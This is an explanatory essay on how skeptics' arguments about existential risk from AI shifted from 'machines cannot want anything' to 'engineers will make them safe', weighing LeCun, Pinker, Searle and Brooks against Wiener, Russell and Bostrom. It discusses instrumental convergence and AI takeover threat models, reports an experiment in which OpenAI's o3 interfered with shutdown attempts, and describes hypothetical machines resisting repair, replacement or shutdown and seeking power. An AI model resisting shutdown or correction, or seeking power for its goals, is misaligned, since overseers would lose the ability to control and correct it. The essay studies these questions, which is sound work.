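# From "AI cannot be dangerous" to "safe AI will be engineered": how skeptics' arguments changed

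## The argument for danger and the places where it can be denied

Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the possibility that AI systems could cause human extinction or leave people permanently unable to decide their own future. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) separate two routes to extinction. People might misuse AI or have accidents with it, for instance by using it to design a biological weapon. Or an AI system might pursue goals that conflict with human interests, and people might be unable to stop it. Most of the literature concerns the second route, as does the long debate between those who worry about AI and the skeptics. A skeptic here is someone who doubts that AI systems acting on unwanted goals pose a serious threat to humanity, even if they expect other harms from AI, such as a flood of AI-written scams.

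Five people come up repeatedly. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, is the best-known skeptic among people who build AI. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, reports that LeCun puts the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe at effectively zero. Steven Pinker, a psychologist at Harvard, has argued against the fear of AI in writing for a general audience. Tony Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, wrote a skeptical essay with LeCun in 2019. Stuart Russell and Yoshua Bengio are on the worried side. Russell, of the University of California, Berkeley, co-wrote the standard AI textbook and later wrote a book about keeping AI systems under control. Bengio, who shared LeCun's Turing Award, argues that intelligent machines could endanger civilization.

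### The argument in five premises

Philosophers cut the argument for danger into pieces of different sizes. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026), in *AI Survival Stories*, work with two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, uses six. Five are enough to show where the skeptics get off:

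1. People will build very capable AI systems.
2. Capability does not fix a system's goals.
3. Most goals give a capable system reasons to keep power and avoid shutdown.
4. Builders will in fact produce systems with goals that nobody wanted.
5. Nobody will catch and correct the failure in time.

The argument needs all five premises, so a skeptic has to reject only one. Suppose, for illustration, that someone gives each premise an 80 percent chance of being true, assuming the earlier ones are true. The chance that all five hold is then about 33 percent. If they lower any one premise to 5 percent, the total falls to about 2 percent. If they instead give every premise 50 percent, the total is about 3 percent. Two people who both give the whole argument a few percent may therefore disagree about almost every premise.

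Carlsmith assigned probabilities to six premises in this way and estimated a roughly 5 percent chance of catastrophe by 2070, which he raised to above 10 percent a year later. *The Problem*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), is at the high end of the range. MIRI's leaders put the chance of extinction above 90 percent unless governments step in soon.

### Will anyone build such systems, and when?

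Carlsmith counts a system as "very capable" only if it meets three conditions: it outperforms the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy or persuasion; it makes and carries out plans; and it models with reasonable accuracy what it could do with power over people. A calculator, for example, meets none of these conditions, even though it outperforms every human at arithmetic.

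Cappelen and colleagues describe two ways in which such systems might never be built. Scientific barriers might prevent it, or humanity might ban the research. Past progress and the money and talent that companies are putting in are evidence against scientific barriers causing a permanent halt. A ban would need nearly the whole world to agree, because each developer stands to gain from continuing while the risk falls on everybody. Cappelen and colleagues think accidents, long public debate, or even persuasion by AI systems could bring about such agreement.

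People often confuse the objection that such machines are too far off with the claim that nobody will ever build them, but the objection disputes only the timing and denies none of the five premises. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, 2023) traces many versions of it, including the remark that worrying about AI is like worrying about overpopulation on Mars. The paper reproduces the reply that nobody is moving billions of people to Mars, whereas laboratories are already spending heavily on increasingly capable AI. A closer comparison would be a plan to settle Mars without considering what the settlers would breathe.

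In Field's survey of 111 AI researchers and engineers, 42 percent agreed that artificial general intelligence was too far away to be worth worrying about. Field defined the term as AI better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. Only about one in ten of those invited took part, so the figure is rough, and it dates from early 2025 at the latest. The objection that such AI is too far away concerns only timing, so every advance in AI weakens it, and a skeptic can drop it without changing any other view.

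### Goals and the pursuit of power

Having a "goal" here does not require feelings or human-like desires. MIRI's example is the chess program Stockfish, which plays to win whatever the opponent does and finds a new plan when a move blocks the old one. Builders usually direct a system by giving it an objective, a quantity they program or train it to raise or lower. Engineers also call this a reward, cost or objective function. In a car's satellite navigation, the objective is travel time.

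The orthogonality thesis is the claim that almost any level of intelligence can in principle be combined with almost any final goal, a goal an agent pursues for its own sake. For example, a locksmith and a burglar can be equally skilled with locks. Bostrom (2012) named the thesis in *The Superintelligent Will*, and *Orthogonality Analysis and Metaethics* likens it to David Hume's view that reason and morality are independent. Because the thesis is only about which combinations of intelligence and goal could exist, it leaves open which ones engineers will build, and Pinker has used this gap to support the skeptics' case.

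Some people reject the orthogonality thesis outright. Swoboda and colleagues quote a 2024 interview in which the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell doubted that a superintelligent system would fail to care about human values, such as the wrongness of killing everyone. *Taxonomy of AI-risk counterarguments*, a forum post that sorts skeptics by the step they deny, includes the stronger claim that any sufficiently intelligent being would recognize objective moral truths and adopt them. The evidence on this step is mostly philosophical and concerns whether understanding a moral reason brings a motive to act on it. Stockfish counts a little in favour of the thesis, since superhuman skill at chess has not widened its aims, but it has no understanding of morality that could have changed them.

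Instrumental convergence is the claim that most final goals give a capable agent reason to stay running, gain resources and avoid having its goal changed. *Risks from power-seeking AI systems*, a guide from the careers charity 80,000 Hours, gives the example of a driver who must get fuel to reach another city, and who would need to do much the same for any other city. Russell gives a similar example of a robot that cannot fetch the coffee once someone has switched it off. Neither example requires a survival instinct, so the common objection that self-preservation won't appear unless somebody programs it in does not directly address the claim. Yampolskiy's survey *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021) lists that objection among the technical ones.

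A better objection comes from Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, who finds three claims under the one name:

- Power would raise the chance of success for a wide range of goals.
- A wide range of intelligent agents would actually pursue power.
- They would pursue it so far that success would permanently disempower humanity.

The argument for danger needs the claim that an AI would do whatever it takes to gain power, but the usual defences support only the weaker claim that power would be useful to it. Money would help Thorstad with many goals, but Thorstad would not rob a bank even if sure of getting away with it, because Thorstad also cares about other people's welfare and the rule of law. An AI with several goals might likewise find power useful without being willing to do whatever it takes to get it. One reply is that Thorstad's scruples are themselves goals,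 and someone would have to give the AI comparable ones. Much of the dispute is then about what builders will manage to do.

Mathematical work has not settled whether artificial agents would seek power by default. In 2021, Alexander Turner and colleagues tried to prove that, in a certain sense, most reward functions favour keeping one's options open, and therefore favour power. Thorstad argues that the result does not establish that catastrophe would follow. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) describes several papers by philosophers who doubt the premise, and concedes that no satisfactory general formalization yet existed.

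The evidence from real systems has grown stronger since 2023, when *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* judged it weak and the conceptual case for power-seeking relatively strong. 80,000 Hours now cites experiments, including one in which OpenAI's o3 model interfered with attempts to shut it down, though it calls the evidence far from definitive. In Field's survey of experts, 51 percent agreed that drives toward self-preservation and control will emerge in advanced AI, and 37 percent agreed that future AIs will be tools without goals of their own. About 63 percent had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name, so a fair number of those who rejected the conclusion had probably never encountered the argument.

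### Will builders get it wrong, and will anyone notice in time?

Alignment means making a system's goals and behaviour match what its designers or users intend. Satellite navigation is aligned with a driver when it picks the route the driver would have chosen with a full view of the roads. If its only goal is to minimise travel time, it may work perfectly and still send lorries past a school just as the children come out. Its objective is then misspecified, meaning that it leaves out or misstates something people care about, so that pursuing it well causes harm. The stock example in the literature is King Midas, whose wish for a golden touch took no account of food.

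Training an AI system on the correct objective does not guarantee that it learns the correct goal, either. Thorstad describes an agent that researchers trained to open chests with keys. The agent also learned to seek keys, and in places with many keys it collected them and ignored the chests. MIRI considers such failures the deeper problem because, it argues, developers "grow" modern AI systems through training and can neither give a system a particular goal nor check that it has that goal.

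Skeptics about this premise can point to large language models (LLMs), which developers train first to predict text and then to follow instructions. Russell imagined a superintelligent system that, when told to cure cancer as fast as possible, gives every living person tumours to run trials. Thorstad put the case to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and it refused, giving sensible moral reasons. Thorstad infers that nobody may assume future systems will read instructions that literally, since current ones no longer do.

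That is a fair reply to the idea of a machine too dense to know what people meant, but a weaker one to the premise itself, which concerns what guides a system's actions. MIRI answers that an AI can pass an ethics test without having human values, and a refusal in conversation cannot show that it has them. Thorstad can answer that the known cases of misgeneralized goals are far from catastrophic in scale, and that many of them involve very simple systems.

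LeCun instead proposes a different kind of machine, which he calls objective-driven AI. It plans its actions to meet a given objective, subject to built-in guardrails, which are constraints or cost terms meant to stop it from taking harmful actions while it pursues its task. To plan, it needs a world model, the part that predicts what will happen if it takes a given action. In satellite navigation, the map with its traffic forecast is a crude world model, and the driver's instruction to avoid toll roads is a crude guardrail. Guardrails for a machine that acts in the open world would be much harder to write, and it is unclear whether anyone can write them.

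Even if a system with an unwanted goal exists, people might notice and repair it, as they do with most faulty technology. Carlsmith worries that this fault is different in kind, because a strategic system with a conflicting goal would resist repair, unlike nuclear contamination, which is merely hard to clean up. MIRI adds that some problems may appear only once systems are so powerful that a first failure could leave no chance to correct it.

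LeCun expects capability to arrive gradually and countermeasures to keep pace. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2025) used language models to extract arguments from the Lex Fridman podcast, and compared LeCun's with those of Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks permanent control of AI is impossible. Both men treat extinction as unacceptable. They disagree about how fast capability will come, whether good AI systems could make a disaster recoverable, and whether the history of countermeasures is any guide to a risk that allows no second chance. Data on the pace of progress bear on the first disagreement, but there are no direct data yet on a failure of this kind, because none has happened.

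### From what is possible to what is tractable

Skeptics once mainly argued that machines have no will or drives. In effect, they denied that a machine's capability leaves open what its goals will be, or that having goals gives it reasons to keep power. Many skeptics now grant both points, at least for the sake of argument, and say that builders will choose safe objectives, add guardrails and fix what goes wrong.

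Skeptics who hold the earlier position claim that AI cannot be dangerous. One clear counterexample would refute this strong claim, even a single laboratory machine that resists shutdown to finish an ordinary task. Skeptics who hold the later position accept that a dangerous machine could exist but deny that avoiding one is very difficult. A laboratory counterexample weakens this position much less, because they can answer that laboratories exist to find such faults. Thought experiments weaken it even less. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes the general point that research on badly specified objectives can show a way that a system may fail without establishing any probability of extinction.

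The remaining question is tractability, or how readily people can solve the problem with the time, methods and incentives they have. Carlsmith had already framed it this way in 2021, with the premise that it will be *much harder* to build systems that do not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do and still look attractive to deploy. The relevant evidence is how often safeguards fail, how much they slow a product down, and whether leading firms accept that slowdown when a rival does not.

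If machines cannot have dangerous goals, as skeptics used to argue, nobody needs to do anything. The newer argument, that engineers will prevent such goals, requires every developer with a comparable system to actually do so. A tractable problem can still go unsolved for years because nobody works on it. 80,000 Hours, which is worried about the dangers of AI, also considers the problem tractable and urges people to work on it for that reason. It disagrees with those who expect the solution to arrive as a by-product of making AI useful.

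Whether any particular skeptic has moved from one position to the other is an open question. Yampolskiy's 2021 list already contained both the claim that drives have to be programmed in and the claim that safety is so easy it will be solved automatically, so the newer argument is not all that new. Koçak and colleagues also found six chains of reasoning on the podcast to the effect that AI lacks dangerous drives because it is designed and not evolved. A speaker who says this is both denying the drives and trusting the designers. Carlsmith notes that several writers have accused the case for danger of shifting ground too, and replies that its basic thrust has stayed fairly constant. A change in which argument someone puts first is weak evidence of a change of mind. An explicit concession from LeCun, Pinker or Zador of a premise that the same person had earlier rejected would be better evidence.

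## The early denials: machines have no will and no drive to dominate

People who say that machines "don't want anything" may mean that machines have no goals at all, or only that they lack the harmful drives, such as a hunger for power, that evolution gave to animals. The social psychologist Roy Baumeister makes both claims within a few lines of *Machines Think but Don't Want, and Hence Aren't Dangerous* (2015). He writes that a computer doesn't care about survival because evolution did not design it, and then that it doesn't care about anything. If the broader claim were true, the remark about evolution would be unnecessary. A single machine that pursues a goal is enough to refute the claim that machines have no goals, but not the claim that they lack harmful drives.

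### Wiener, Samuel and the machine that only obeys

Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, helped start the dispute over goals with *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, a lecture that *Science* printed in May 1960. Wiener (1960) attacked the popular belief that a machine can produce only what someone has put into it. People inferred from this belief that a machine must always stay under its maker's control, and so they dismissed warnings about machines.

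Wiener's evidence came from programs that played checkers. The simplest kind of game-playing program gives a numerical weight to each feature of a position, such as the pieces gained or how freely they can move, and plays the move with the highest total. A learning program also reviews past games, works out which weights fit the wins better than the losses, and uses them in later games. Wiener reported that after 10 to 20 hours of this, such a program could clearly outplay the person who had written it.

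He thought people could understand machines, but worried that the understanding might come too late, because a machine can finish a task long before anyone has worked out how it was doing it. One of his examples is a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity. The owner may go bankrupt from the stock of unsaleable bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. If the factory makes 100,000 bottles a day at 10 pence each and customers buy 60,000, then after 180 days the warehouse holds 7.2 million unsold bottles that cost £720,000 to make. The program's objective would still have gone up by 100,000 every day, because it counts only the bottles made.

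Wiener also imagined a learning machine that decides when to push the button in a nuclear war. Its designers would have to train it on war games, because learning from real nuclear wars would probably kill everyone. If the rules for winning the game differ from what the country wants, the machine may win on points at the cost of national survival. Wiener wrote that people who use machines too fast to interrupt had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire".

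Arthur Samuel of IBM, who had written a checkers program that learned in this way, replied in *Science* that September. In the extract in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he says that a machine "does not possess a will" and that, malfunctions aside, only what people put into it comes out. He says any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or "subsidiary intentions derived from these" by rules that the programmer also wrote. He argues that anyone who disagrees must either believe in magic or think that human will is an illusion.

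Samuel's own research makes this hard to accept as it stands. His *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* reported that a program could learn, in 8 or 10 hours of machine time, to play a better game than the person who wrote it. He gave it the rules, a sense of direction and an incomplete list of features that might matter, but he did not know how much weight each feature deserved or even whether it should count for or against a move. The program found the weights using a method he had supplied. Everything it did still followed from its code and its games, so in that causal sense he was right that nothing came out which had not gone in. But Wiener's warning applies as long as the programmer does not know in advance what will come out.

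Samuel also concedes a good deal by allowing for subsidiary intentions. If the bottle factory's program bought sand on credit to keep the furnaces running, the owner would be horrified. Yet the purchase would be a subsidiary intention in exactly Samuel's sense, because it would follow from the owner's instruction by the programmer's own rules.

Samuel's reply works better against another passage, in which Wiener compared the machine to a clever Greek slave in a Roman household who must often have dominated his master's actions instead of obeying his wishes. Wiener argued that complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together. But a slave's intelligence threatens his master because the slave would rather be living a life of his own. Wiener gave no reason to think that a machine has any such desire, and the bottle factory example works as a warning without assuming one.

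Wiener had once denied that machines have a will. Samuel (1981), in *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, quotes him writing in 1952 that the danger of machines lay in "our own stupidities and shortcomings" and not in any independent will. Samuel thought Wiener was calm then partly because he believed computers would always be severely limited. The bottle factory still fits the 1952 description, so Wiener could become far more worried by 1960 without changing his mind about will. He had added speed and learning to his account of the danger. Samuel judged Wiener's fears "largely unjustified" because computers had done so much good. That record is fair evidence about the computers of the time, but very few of them chose their own means to an end.

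### Searle, Brooks and the missing motives

The philosopher John Searle gave the denial of goals a more careful form in October 2014, when he reviewed Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* for the *New York Review of Books*. He wrote that computers have "no intelligence, no motivation, no autonomy, and no agency", a line that Hibbard (2014), in *Comment on John Searle's "What Your Computer Can't Know"*, singles out. Longer extracts appear in MIRI's *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* (2015), and from them the argument runs roughly as follows:

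1. The danger is that a superintelligent machine will set out to destroy people from motives of its own.
2. Nothing has real motives unless it is conscious.
3. Computers are not conscious, and engineers merely design them to behave as if they had a psychology.
4. Therefore the danger is not real.

Searle misdescribes the danger. Bostrom wrote in the book that he was defining superintelligence without taking a position on consciousness, and MIRI points out that Searle does not mention the passage. Bostrom's argument does not depend on whether motives require consciousness or whether a computer could ever be conscious, which philosophers have debated for decades.

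Searle discusses Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. He argues that Kasparov had to be conscious that he was playing chess in order to play it, whereas Deep Blue was conscious of nothing and so did not literally play chess. Even if Searle is right, Deep Blue did not need consciousness to defeat Kasparov.

A chess program of this type scores positions, works through its own possible moves and the opponent's replies, and picks the move whose worst outcome is least bad. Suppose capturing a pawn leads to a score of +1 if the opponent misses a trap and −8 if the opponent springs it, while a quiet bishop move leads to +0.3 after a weak reply and +0.1 after the best one. The program compares −8 with +0.1 and moves the bishop. An onlooker would say that it saw the trap and wanted to keep its queen. The calculation doesn't require any feeling of desire,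 but the program, like Stockfish, still has a goal in the only sense that the argument for danger needs. MIRI asks the reader to imagine being trapped on a giant chessboard where Deep Blue steers a robotic knight that can crush people. The prisoner's safety would depend on which positions the computer tends to bring about and how good it is at doing so.

Searle accepted part of this. *Searle vs Bostrom* (Forumite, 2022) quotes him granting that behaviour is enough to win at chess, but insisting that if we are worried about malice, the malice has to be real. Bostrom's scenario doesn't involve malice, though. Searle also found it easy to imagine robots that a conscious person has programmed to kill every human in sight. On his own view, those robots would have no beliefs or desires, yet they could still kill people. The remaining possibility is that a programmer might produce something harmful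 by mistake, and knowing whether a machine is conscious doesn't help us assess that possibility.

In 2012 defective code in the trading algorithms of Knight Capital, an American financial firm, lost the company $440 million in 45 minutes. MIRI uses the case to show that software can do great damage without ill will. However, the damage was financial and soon over, and much defective code simply stops working. MIRI acknowledges that Bostrom's argument requires a mistake that leaves the system competent. Searle gave no reason to think such mistakes impossible. He observed in his review that computers are not alive or awake, as did the investor Marc Andreessen when he revived the same denial in 2023, but this does not rule out such mistakes.

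In *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat* (2014), on the website Robohub, the roboticist Rodney Brooks wrote that recent advances in machine learning did nothing to give a machine "intent" or overarching goals. His former company, iRobot, makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner, which was perhaps the robot with the most volition then in use. It comes out on schedule, finds its way around moved furniture, and circles a dirty patch until the sound of dirt in its suction system falls below a threshold. But it does not know that people or houses exist, and it treats a person as one more obstacle. Brooks argued that a malevolent machine would need intentions, dexterity and a deep understanding of humans, all of which were most likely centuries away.

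This accurately described the robots of 2014, but it is a weaker reason for calm. A Roomba is safe because it is small and slows down near obstacles, not because it has no concept of people. A combine harvester that could not tell a farmer from a fence post would be dangerous even if it had no intentions towards farmers.

Russell answered Brooks and others along these lines, in a reply that MIRI quotes. He wrote that the concern was the ability to make high-quality decisions, not "spooky emergent consciousness," and that a person may have written the objective for those decisions badly. If the objective depends on only some of the things a system can change, the system will often push the others to extreme values. In Wiener's factory, the objective includes output but not unsold stock, so nothing in the objective limits how much stock builds up.

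Brooks's remaining argument is mostly about timing. He cited a study of 95 predictions of human-level AI to show that nobody knows when it will come, yet he himself put malevolent AI centuries away. Kaj Sotala, who co-wrote the study, pointed out that ignorance should make people less confident both that it is near and that it is far off. Brooks also expected that, with spectacular luck, AI would have the intentionality of a lizard within 30 years. Ten years later GPT-4o could explain what is wrong with giving people tumours in order to study cancer, which is more than any lizard understands about human concerns. Dexterity has come more slowly. In November 2026 Robohub reported that the AI100 report listed embodied AI, meaning AI that acts through a physical body, among the open grand challenges. But not every kind of harm requires dexterity, and Knight Capital's algorithms did harm without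 a body.

### The argument from evolution

Pinker's view of machine minds is close to the opposite of Searle's. *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating* (Pinker, 2015), an answer to the website Edge's annual question, treats thinking as a kind of computation and motivation as "a kind of feedback and control", both of which a machine can in principle have. But Pinker denies that a very intelligent machine would therefore want to dominate. "Being smart is not the same as wanting something," he writes, and he argues that people who expect robots to depose their masters are projecting an alpha-male psychology onto intelligence.

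Zador and LeCun developed the point at greater length in *Don't Fear the Terminator*, published in *Scientific American* in September 2019. LeCun was still relying on it in June 2023. At a Meta event in Paris, he dismissed the worry about extinction (Kahn, 2023, *Meta's chief A.I. scientist calls A.I. doomers 'preposterous'*) and told the BBC that AI would not take over the world, calling the idea "a projection of human nature on machines" (Digital Trends, *AI 'godfather' says fears of existential threat are overblown*). He had not softened his conclusion by May 2026, when he called extinction fears "extremely destructive" (Axios, 2026, *AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age*).

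Put together, the argument has these steps:

1. Intelligence is the ability to find means to a goal, and it does not supply the goal.
2. The drive to dominate comes from natural selection, in species where dominance helped individuals to survive and reproduce.
3. AI systems did not evolve by natural selection.
4. So they have no drive to dominate, unless somebody builds one in.
5. So they will not try to take over.

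Skeptics and Bostrom agree that intelligence is separate from goals, which is the core of his orthogonality thesis. Zador and LeCun compare intelligence to horns, claws and wings, which also help animals survive, and argue that intelligence alone no more generates a drive for domination than horns do.

Zador and LeCun use other intelligent animals to argue that the drive to dominate is separate from intelligence. Female Asian elephants live in close cooperative groups without clear hierarchies, while males live in looser groups and often fight for dominance, because only the strongest can mate with receptive females. Orangutans live mostly alone. The females do not seek dominance, and the males occasionally fight over access to them. Zador and LeCun conclude that dominance-seeking correlates more with testosterone than with intelligence. The comparison is decent, since male and female elephants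 are presumably about equally intelligent but behave very differently. Zador and LeCun also remark, without data, that the people who seek power are rarely the smartest, but their argument does not depend on this.

AI systems did not evolve as animals did, but they may still inherit something from creatures that did. Zador and LeCun were writing before chatbots became widespread. An LLM learns by predicting text, much of which came from ambitious, jealous or frightened people, and it can certainly reproduce their words. Whether it also picks up anything that deserves to be called a drive has to be tested by experiment, because its lack of ancestors does not settle the question.

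A larger difficulty is that natural selection also gave humans most of the traits that make them tolerable to one another. In City A.M.'s *Facebook's AI chief says intelligent machines are not a threat to humanity*, LeCun says that human traits such as violence and jealousy would appear in machines only if people explicitly put them there. By the same reasoning, machines would also lack goodwill, including pity and reluctance to hurt a bystander, unless people put it there. Pinker suggested that AI might naturally develop along female lines, able to solve problems but with no desire to annihilate innocents. MIRI replied that intuitions about aggressive and nurturing people are no guide to a machine that shares neither disposition.

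LeCun's comparison of machines with clever employees has the same problem. In *Yann Thoughts*, Harrison Dupré reports that LeCun asked why people would feel threatened by leading machines smarter than they are, when political, business and military leaders already have staff who are smarter. LeCun added that evolution had made humans a social species with a hierarchical structure. If that is why clever staff accept a less clever boss, machines that did not evolve lack the willingness to follow as well as the urge to lead, and their designers would have to build in that willingness.

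### Seeking power as a means

The argument from evolution does establish that a machine will not inherit a lust for power merely by becoming intelligent. Films in which a computer wakes up and decides that it ought to rule get the psychology wrong, and the belief that clever creatures always want to be in charge is not a good reason to fear AI.

AI systems could still seek power, because instrumental convergence needs no inherited drive. On Zador and LeCun's account, male elephants fight for dominance because the winners get to mate, so dominance is already a means to another end. Natural selection made it an instinct, so the elephant does not have to work out the connection. A machine that plans could work it out, given a goal that control over people or resources would serve. The comparison with horns fails here because horns have no part in deciding how they are used, whereas finding useful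 means is what intelligence does, on the definition that Pinker, Zador and LeCun all use.

MIRI makes a related point with invasive species, which can drive their competitors to extinction without hating them or having evolved to attack them in particular. The analogy shows that harm doesn't require hostility, but invasive species still have strong evolved drives to feed and breed. The chess program is a better example of how a system can pursue a goal without evolved drives. It has none, and it protects its queen because losing her usually loses the game.

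Pagel (2015), in *Machines That Can Think Will Do More Good Than Harm*, argues that only things that want to stay alive have self-interest, and that computers do not mind being switched off. They probably do not, but a machine with a task has a reason to avoid being switched off whether or not it minds, as Russell's coffee-fetching robot is meant to show. Baumeister came close to seeing this when he joked that computers with an urge to prolong their existence would turn against the computer industry, because newer and better models make them obsolete. His reasoning is sound even without the urge, since the program that runs Wiener's factory would have the same reason to resist being replaced by one that would make fewer bottles.

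## Accepting that intelligence and goals are separate

Pinker wrote in 2015 that being smart is not the same as wanting something. People warning about the dangers of AI had already made that idea a premise of their own argument. In the 2012 paper that named the orthogonality thesis, Bostrom wrote: "Intelligence and final goals are orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary." He added that "more or less any level of intelligence" could in principle go with "more or less any final goal". "Orthogonal" means at right angles. If intelligence and goals were the two axes of a graph, nearly every point would represent an agent that could exist.

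Intelligence here means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to an end. Bostrom writes "more or less" because he allows some exceptions. A very simple system may lack the memory for a complicated goal, and an intelligent system that strongly wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. Otherwise the system can have any goal, however strange. His examples are counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, calculating digits of pi forever, and making as many paperclips as possible.

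### What the thesis leaves open

The thesis is only a claim about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, though readers often take it for something stronger. It does not imply that engineers could build every combination with equal ease. Bostrom says in a footnote that giving a superintelligent machine a chosen goal might be hard in practice, and he thought a simple goal like counting sand would be easier to build in than anything resembling human values. The thesis also does not imply that the machines people build will probably have goals that nobody wanted. The argument for danger depends on that claim too, and it requires separate support.

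Suppose a superintelligent machine could have any of 1,000 final goals, and that people could live well alongside 10 of them. If the goal were picked at random, the chance of a bad one would be 99 percent. If builders aimed for one of the 10 and succeeded 999 times in 1,000, the chance would be 0.1 percent. The orthogonality thesis is true in both cases. The danger depends on how people choose the goal and how reliably they can give it to the machine. Bostrom lists the designers' competence as one basis for predicting what a superintelligence will do, so someone who accepts his thesis and trusts the designers can be calm without contradicting themselves.

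The thesis does remove one reason not to worry, which is the hope that any machine intelligent enough to be dangerous would be too intelligent to have a bad goal.

### The same premise on both sides

Pinker has accepted the thesis by name. In the Future of Life Institute's *Steven Pinker and Stuart Russell on the Foundations, Benefits, and Possible Existential* (2020), a podcast conversation with Russell, he called it a "fancy-schmancy way of referring to Hume's distinction between our goals and our intelligence". Hume had written that reason is the slave of the passions, which Pinker takes to mean that reasoning cannot supply the goals it serves. He said much the same three years later in Quillette's *There’s Nothing Mystical About the Idea that Ideas Change History* (2023), an interview in which he added that a system's goals need not include keeping itself in power or even alive. His argument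 runs:

1. Intelligence does not supply a system's goals.
2. So a machine does not acquire the goal of gaining power by becoming more intelligent.
3. A machine has whatever goals its designers give it.
4. So a very intelligent machine need not want power.

The same argument can be made with "looking after people" in place of "gaining power". A machine does not acquire the goal of looking after people by becoming more intelligent, so a very intelligent machine need not want our good. Anyone who accepts the original argument has to accept this one, because it uses the same premise in the same way. Both conclusions are about what a machine need not want, which is a weaker claim than what it will not want. Together they leave the machine's goals open, and only the third step, about designers, can settle them. Pinker's confidence therefore depends on the designers, even where he seems to base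 it on the nature of intelligence.

Not wanting power is also different from not caring about people. A machine that doesn't want power for its own sake may still seek it as a means to other goals, by instrumental convergence, and one that doesn't care about people may still treat them well for the same kind of reason. For example, a delivery company's software has a reason to keep customers happy as long as they can switch to a competitor. That reason disappears once the machine no longer depends on them, and gaining power is one way to stop depending on them.

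In the podcast Pinker called the argument about means fallacious, at least as a claim that every intelligent system must preserve itself at all costs. He pointed out that his iPhone does nothing to stop him dropping it into a toilet, and that a honeybee dies when it stings because evolution has programmed it to protect the colony and not itself. The examples refute the claim that complex systems must always protect themselves, but the phone makes no plans, and the bee gives up its life when that serves its goal. Instrumental convergence likewise predicts that a machine would protect itself when survival helped with its task and sacrifice itself when that helped more.

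### "Artificially stupid"

Pinker has another argument about machines that might do harm without wanting power. ArtsJournal's *Afraid The Robots Will Take Over?* reprints a passage in which he considers a system that makes paperclips while "oblivious to every other goal", such as not turning human beings into paperclips. He calls such a system "artificially stupid" rather than artificially intelligent. He told Quillette that intelligence consists of satisfying multiple goals, not just one regardless of the others.

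This is hard to reconcile with Hume. In a 2022 essay that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson published on his blog in *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!* (Aaronson 2022), Pinker wrote that a goal is neither intelligent nor unintelligent. His example was a basketball strategy that is intelligent if you are trying to win the game and stupid if you are trying to throw it. By that test, turning people into paperclips is a stupid plan if the goal is to run a stationery business, but an intelligent one if the goal is to have as many paperclips as possible and the plan works.

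Perhaps Pinker means only that an intelligent system balances whatever goals it has. That is compatible with the orthogonality thesis, but it doesn't make the system safe. Suppose a program that runs a paperclip factory has three goals. It gains a point for each tonne of clips and loses a point for each tonne of wasted wire and each unit of electricity. If the factory shares the river with the local town, it makes 100 tonnes of clips, wastes 10 tonnes of wire and uses 20 units of electricity, for a score of 70. If it takes all the town's water for cooling, it makes 130 tonnes, wastes 10 and uses 15 units, for a score of 105. The program therefore takes the water, which balances its three goals perfectly but leaves the town with nothing to drink. A penalty for cutting off the water would change the decision only if somebody thought to add it and set it above 35 points.

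Russell made the general point in the podcast that several goals amount to one ranking of possible futures, and that what matters is whether it matches the ranking people would want. He said that however many things designers include, they will leave some out, because people don't think to list things that nobody is considering changing. His example was the colour of the sky, which is on no list of human values, though many people would be upset if a machine turned it orange with pink stripes. Pinker answered that the scare stories all involve a single goal. That is a fair criticism of the stories, but the thirsty town example shows that adding goals does not by itself remove the problem.

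Or perhaps Pinker means that intelligence includes giving weight to what people care about. In that case the paperclip machine is unintelligent by definition, but Pinker no longer accepts the orthogonality thesis, since high intelligence would rule out many goals. Russell suspected him of using the word this way and suggested talking about a "superoptimizer" instead. Changing the word doesn't change what the machine can do.

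The word "oblivious" also blurs the difference between knowing what people want and caring about it. A good poker player knows that an opponent wants the pot and uses that knowledge to win it. A machine that planned to turn people into paperclips would likewise have to know that they would object, to prepare for their attempts to stop it. Pinker's criticism is much stronger against stories in which a machine misunderstands an instruction.

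Pinker's argument fits best with Hume when "stupid" describes the builders. The ArtsJournal passage goes on to say that no technologically sophisticated society would invent such a system and put it in charge of anything. In the podcast, he pointed out that designers do not give a car the single goal of getting from A to B as fast as possible. They also fit brakes, a muffler and a catalytic converter. This is a reasonable point about mature products, but manufacturers had been selling cars for most of a century before catalytic converters became standard.

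Deep learning trains a neural network, a web of simple connected units, by repeatedly adjusting it to reduce the gap between what it does and what its trainers want. Pinker conceded to Quillette that a single network trained on one goal might well have this kind of stupidity, and that its workings would be too opaque for anyone to see how it was pursuing the goal. He expected future systems to combine networks with explicit goals and constraints that people could inspect. But he also described deep learning as the current fashion in AI, so by his own account the method in fashion might produce an artificially stupid machine.

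### What each side granted

In the 2020 conversation, Pinker granted that a superoptimizer with a single goal would be a menace and that he had perhaps overestimated the common sense of the AI community, but he did not accept that anybody would put such a machine in charge of anything important. Russell agreed that intelligence is not a single scale. He did not find it particularly plausible that superintelligent AI would destroy humanity, because people would probably get early warnings and then either solve the problem or restrict further development. He denied that serious people on his side believed in a will to dominate.

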